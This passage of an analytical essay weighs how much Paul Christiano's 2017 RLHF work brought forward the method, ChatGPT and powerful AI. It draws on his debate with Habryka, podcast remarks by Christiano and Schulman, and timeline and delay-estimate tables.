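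Habryka also remembered an older argument by Christiano that if a lack of RLHF were really holding back commercial products, more people would already be working on RLHF. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, criticized this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when well-informed people put in the effort, and that machine learning had few researchers at the cutting edge. Merton similarly held that a solution becomes inevitable only once enough investigators have turned to the problem.

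Conjecture's point seems right for the years before GPT-3, when hardly anyone had both a strong language model and a budget for annotators. It is weaker after mid-2020. By then OpenAI had paying customers, and GPT-3 kept continuing their instructions as text instead of following them, so its staff would have looked for a fix even without the 2017 work. Google and Meta did not adopt the method before ChatGPT, even though they could read OpenAI's papers, so Habryka is probably right that they would have been slow to discover it themselves. Christiano's case therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI would have done.

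### If others would have done it anyway

One commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference to safety if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. By the commenter's logic, he wrote, building larger language models would make no difference to AI progress either, because somebody would have built them eventually. He added that if RLHF did bring forward a risky technology, that harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

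This reply is convincing but incomplete. If RLHF would otherwise have come a year later, the 2017 work gave safety researchers an extra year to study a working version and companies an extra year to sell a more useful product. A longer head start increases both effects, and the safety benefit may be larger or smaller than the harm.

The benefit depends on what researchers did with the time. Christiano had wanted to move quickly to harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. He admitted that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He said the most compelling argument against his own impact was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models. He had expected AI debate and similar methods to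 give interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100.

Christiano also thought the early work had steered developers toward a cleaner method. With RLHF, a developer can change what the model aims for by changing the reward, which is harder with a collection of improvised fixes. He mentioned that a sufficiently strong model could predict people's judgements without any new human data, so a lab that developed RLHF later might have skipped most of the paid comparisons.

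### Estimates in days and weeks

In a footnote he added long after publishing the essay, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He described both figures as wild guesses. He thought he was probably among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. The estimate includes his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, but not his colleagues' work.

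Habryka thought ChatGPT's release had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he put total investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about what the money would do.

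| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | How much sooner powerful AI comes |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment for a single year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2–5% more investment in total | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by that factor gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka gave a higher estimate because he also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

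The investment figures are uncertain. Another commenter calculated that if four companies invested $50 billion each, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their total staffs were roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. If that is closer to the truth, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase. In that case, either ChatGPT had a much larger effect than Christiano had accepted, or it brought in much less than $10 billion in investment.

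To estimate the effect of RLHF from these figures, one also needs to know how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Habryka put it at half or more, which would make RLHF's share of his 8–16 weeks at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so his figure for RLHF would be close to zero. He also objected to treating the money as if it would never have arrived without ChatGPT, and thought it more reasonable to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

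Credit for a joint result is hard to divide. A commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. Each is therefore responsible for the whole company, and their separate impacts add up to twice the total. The same is true of GPT-3.5 and RLHF if ChatGPT needed both. A correct estimate of what RLHF made possible therefore need not reduce the credit due to the people who built the language model.

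Christiano returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. He thought that faster AI development was bad on balance, but that the publicity around ChatGPT was less harmful than faster development itself, because the world had been preparing for AI much more quickly since the release. Without ChatGPT, he said, GPT-4 or a later model might well have caused the same stir, with less time left before AI became dangerous. He also guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, researchers would later make up half to two-thirds of the lost time because they would find the easy improvements faster, so powerful AI would be delayed by only four to six months.

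### What was ready, and when

Estimating the delay to RLHF itself requires a fixed end point. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 is a reasonable choice because it applied the full method to varied instructions from real customers. The table lists the main steps before it and whether each would still have happened in two imagined histories. The first lacks the 2017 paper and the later work on human feedback at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In the second, nobody motivated by the safety of advanced AI works in the field. The entries are judgements based on who did the work and why.

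| Date | Step | No 2017 paper or follow-ups | No safety-motivated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Akrour's group learns from ranked robot behaviors | Same date | Same date |
| November 2016 | Jaques's group adds a KL penalty to a pretrained network | Same date | Same date |
| June 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer | Same date | Same date |
| 2018 | Kreutzer's group trains a translation system on a learned reward | Same date | Same date |
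| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | Same date | Probably later |
| September 2019 | Böhm's group learns a reward for summaries | About the same | About the same |
| September 2019 | OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-2 with RLHF | Missing | Missing |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | Same date | Later |
| September 2020 | OpenAI's summaries beat those of Reddit users | Missing | Missing |
| Autumn 2021 | FLAN and T0 introduce instruction tuning | Same date | Probably later |
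| January 2022 | Google publishes LaMDA | Same date | Probably later |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT | Later | Later |

Losing a year of work on the method in 2018 would not necessarily have delayed InstructGPT by a year in 2022, because until 2020 the main obstacle was the lack of good enough models. Christiano's 2017 prototype had failed with a small one. Once GPT-3 came out, the remaining work was on the method, and OpenAI needed another 21 months to publish InstructGPT even though its researchers already knew how to do RLHF.

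### Without the 2017 paper

Removing the paper alone would probably have changed little. Irving and Christiano both wanted to work on language anyway. Without the results on Atari games, they would have found it harder to persuade colleagues that a few thousand comparisons could be enough. But if this had delayed their first experiments on language by a full year, to September 2020, GPT-3 would still have been only a few months old. If the people stayed at OpenAI, a delay of zero to six months for InstructGPT seems reasonable.

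The history in the table's third column differs more from the real one, since nobody at OpenAI works on human feedback before GPT-3. The estimate for it assumes that Schulman's team still turns to language models in mid-2020 and wants to make them follow instructions. Two real projects suggest how long that might have taken. Anthropic published its assistant about 15 months after its founding, but it had people who had used the method before, so a team without that experience might have taken six months more. OpenAI took about four years to get from the start of Irving's team to InstructGPT, but it spent perhaps a year of that waiting for a strong enough model.

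| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman's team turns to language models | June 2020 | June 2020 |
| Time needed for a general assistant trained on preferences | 21 months | 36 months |
| Arrival | March 2022 | June 2023 |
| Delay | None | 15 months |

The fast case is generous because it assumes that the team chooses human comparisons almost at once. The team could instead have spent years on supervised training or automatic rewards, as other groups did, or avoided the work for the reason Habryka gave. The method would then have had to come from another company. Google's preference training of May 2023 built on OpenAI's data and results, and without them Google might have needed another one or two years. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning on language models for mathematics and code, and learning a reward from people is a fairly small step from there. This suggests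 a delay of two to three years if OpenAI had not developed the method.

To combine these cases, suppose there is a 75% chance that somebody at OpenAI develops the method, with an average delay of 7.5 months, and a 25% chance that it comes from elsewhere after an average of 30 months. The expected delay is

0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 30 ≈ 13 months

With even odds, the estimate rises to about 19 months. The 75% is a guess based on the commercial pressure on OpenAI after GPT-3 and on Christiano's judgement, after talking to people there, that somebody was bound to think of using reinforcement learning on language models. A reader who finds Habryka more persuasive would choose a lower percentage.

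Even if the 2017 work brought RLHF about a year sooner, Christiano could be right that it brought powerful AI only a few days sooner. If having RLHF made the rest of AI research 1% faster, having it a year sooner would bring powerful AI forward by less than four days. If it made research 10% faster, powerful AI would come about five weeks sooner. So Christiano and Habryka could agree on how much sooner the 2017 work brought the method and still disagree about how much harm it did.

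### Without safety-motivated researchers

Removing everyone motivated by AI safety from this history would also remove Dario Amodei, not just RLHF. Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later said that he had wanted large models partly so that human feedback would work on them. Christiano wrote in the comments on his essay that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models. He thought this mattered more than RLHF.

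Other people would still have built large models. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers introduced the transformer for ordinary work on language, and that Alec Radford's idea of pretraining a transformer to predict text had no connection to alignment. Google published T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. But both came after GPT-2, and GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model. Christiano also listed Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively among the events that had shaped investment in AI, which suggests that the company best placed to replace OpenAI was not trying to build much larger models quickly.

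Schulman has since suggested that the timing depended heavily on what people believed. In Patel's *John Schulman*, he said that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. He mentioned nanoGPT, a small program by one person that runs on a single machine. NanoGPT follows a recipe that others had already worked out, so it is weak evidence of what researchers could have done before they knew that recipe. If Schulman is even roughly right, though, the field went several years without doing something feasible, and it could have gone longer if fewer people had been convinced that scale would work.

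If OpenAI and DeepMind still exist but a model like GPT-3 arrives one to three years late, it appears between mid-2021 and mid-2023. Adding the same 21 to 36 months for developing the method means it arrives between spring 2023 and mid-2026, a delay of one to a little over four years. The upper end is probably too high. Researchers in Heidelberg, Darmstadt and elsewhere would have kept working on learned rewards with smaller models, so part of the method might have been ready when the large model came. A delay of two to three years seems most plausible, but nearly all of this range depends on the guess about GPT-3. If OpenAI had never existed, the delay could be longer, since its founders started it partly out of concern about advanced AI.

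The method might also have had different aims. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Nick Bostrom or the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. The essay accepts that safety advocates sped up progress, but argues that people who blame them for the AI boom wrongly assume the companies would have cared about safety anyway.

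Research outside the safety community gives some idea of what would have been different. eBay rewarded its translation system for matching customers' searches, Jaques's chatbots earned rewards when users laughed or kept talking, and Meta collected thumbs up and thumbs down from visitors. Companies that came to RLHF through this work might well have trained chatbots to keep people's attention before training them to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. They would still have needed to prevent public embarrassments like Sydney, so they could not have ignored safety altogether. But LaMDA's safety rules suggest that companies would have worked on immediate harms without any concern about advanced AI.

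### Without RLHF but with substitutes

If nobody had combined a reward model with reinforcement learning, people would still have wanted a useful chatbot. In that case, the comparison is between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the date when a comparable product with simpler training would have appeared.

The language models would have been ready on time. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, and Schulman said GPT-4 finished that August. FLAN and T0 had introduced instruction tuning in autumn 2021, and OpenAI already had supervised models that followed instructions. Interest in chat was also widespread. Schulman mentioned Google's Meena and LaMDA as earlier examples, although he saw them as more for fun than for work such as rewriting code.

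When Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning tools, Schulman answered, "Not exactly." He said an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close, but he did not think a single round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because even excellent answers are hard for a model to fit if it might not be capable of writing them. To get that close, he suggested several rounds in which people edit the model's own answers and it trains on the edited versions, which would have been "non-trivial".

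DeepMind repeated its training cycle six times for GopherCite, which gives a rough idea of how many rounds a team might need. If each round of editing and training took one to two months, six rounds would take six months to a year. A team that started in early 2022 would have finished between the summer of 2022 and early 2023. If Schulman is right about the substitutes, a product like ChatGPT would therefore have come at most about three months later. This assumes that the developer already had a model like GPT-3.5 and enough experience to organize the editing.

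Habryka thought Sydney had shown that supervised training leaves too many bad answers for a public product. If he was right, a company would have had to add filters, collect conversations that went wrong and train on better replies to them. That might have taken another six to nine months, bringing the total delay to as much as a year. The evidence about Sydney's training is too thin to rule this out. But OpenAI could have released a flawed chatbot and corrected it in public, as Microsoft did.

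These estimates also depend on how strictly one defines RLHF. Schulman remarked that his rounds of editing look "a bit more like RL", because the model learns from corrected versions of its own output. A team that did this would soon have had a large collection of comparisons, each an answer paired with a better version, and some of the team would probably have thought of training a model to predict which version people prefer.
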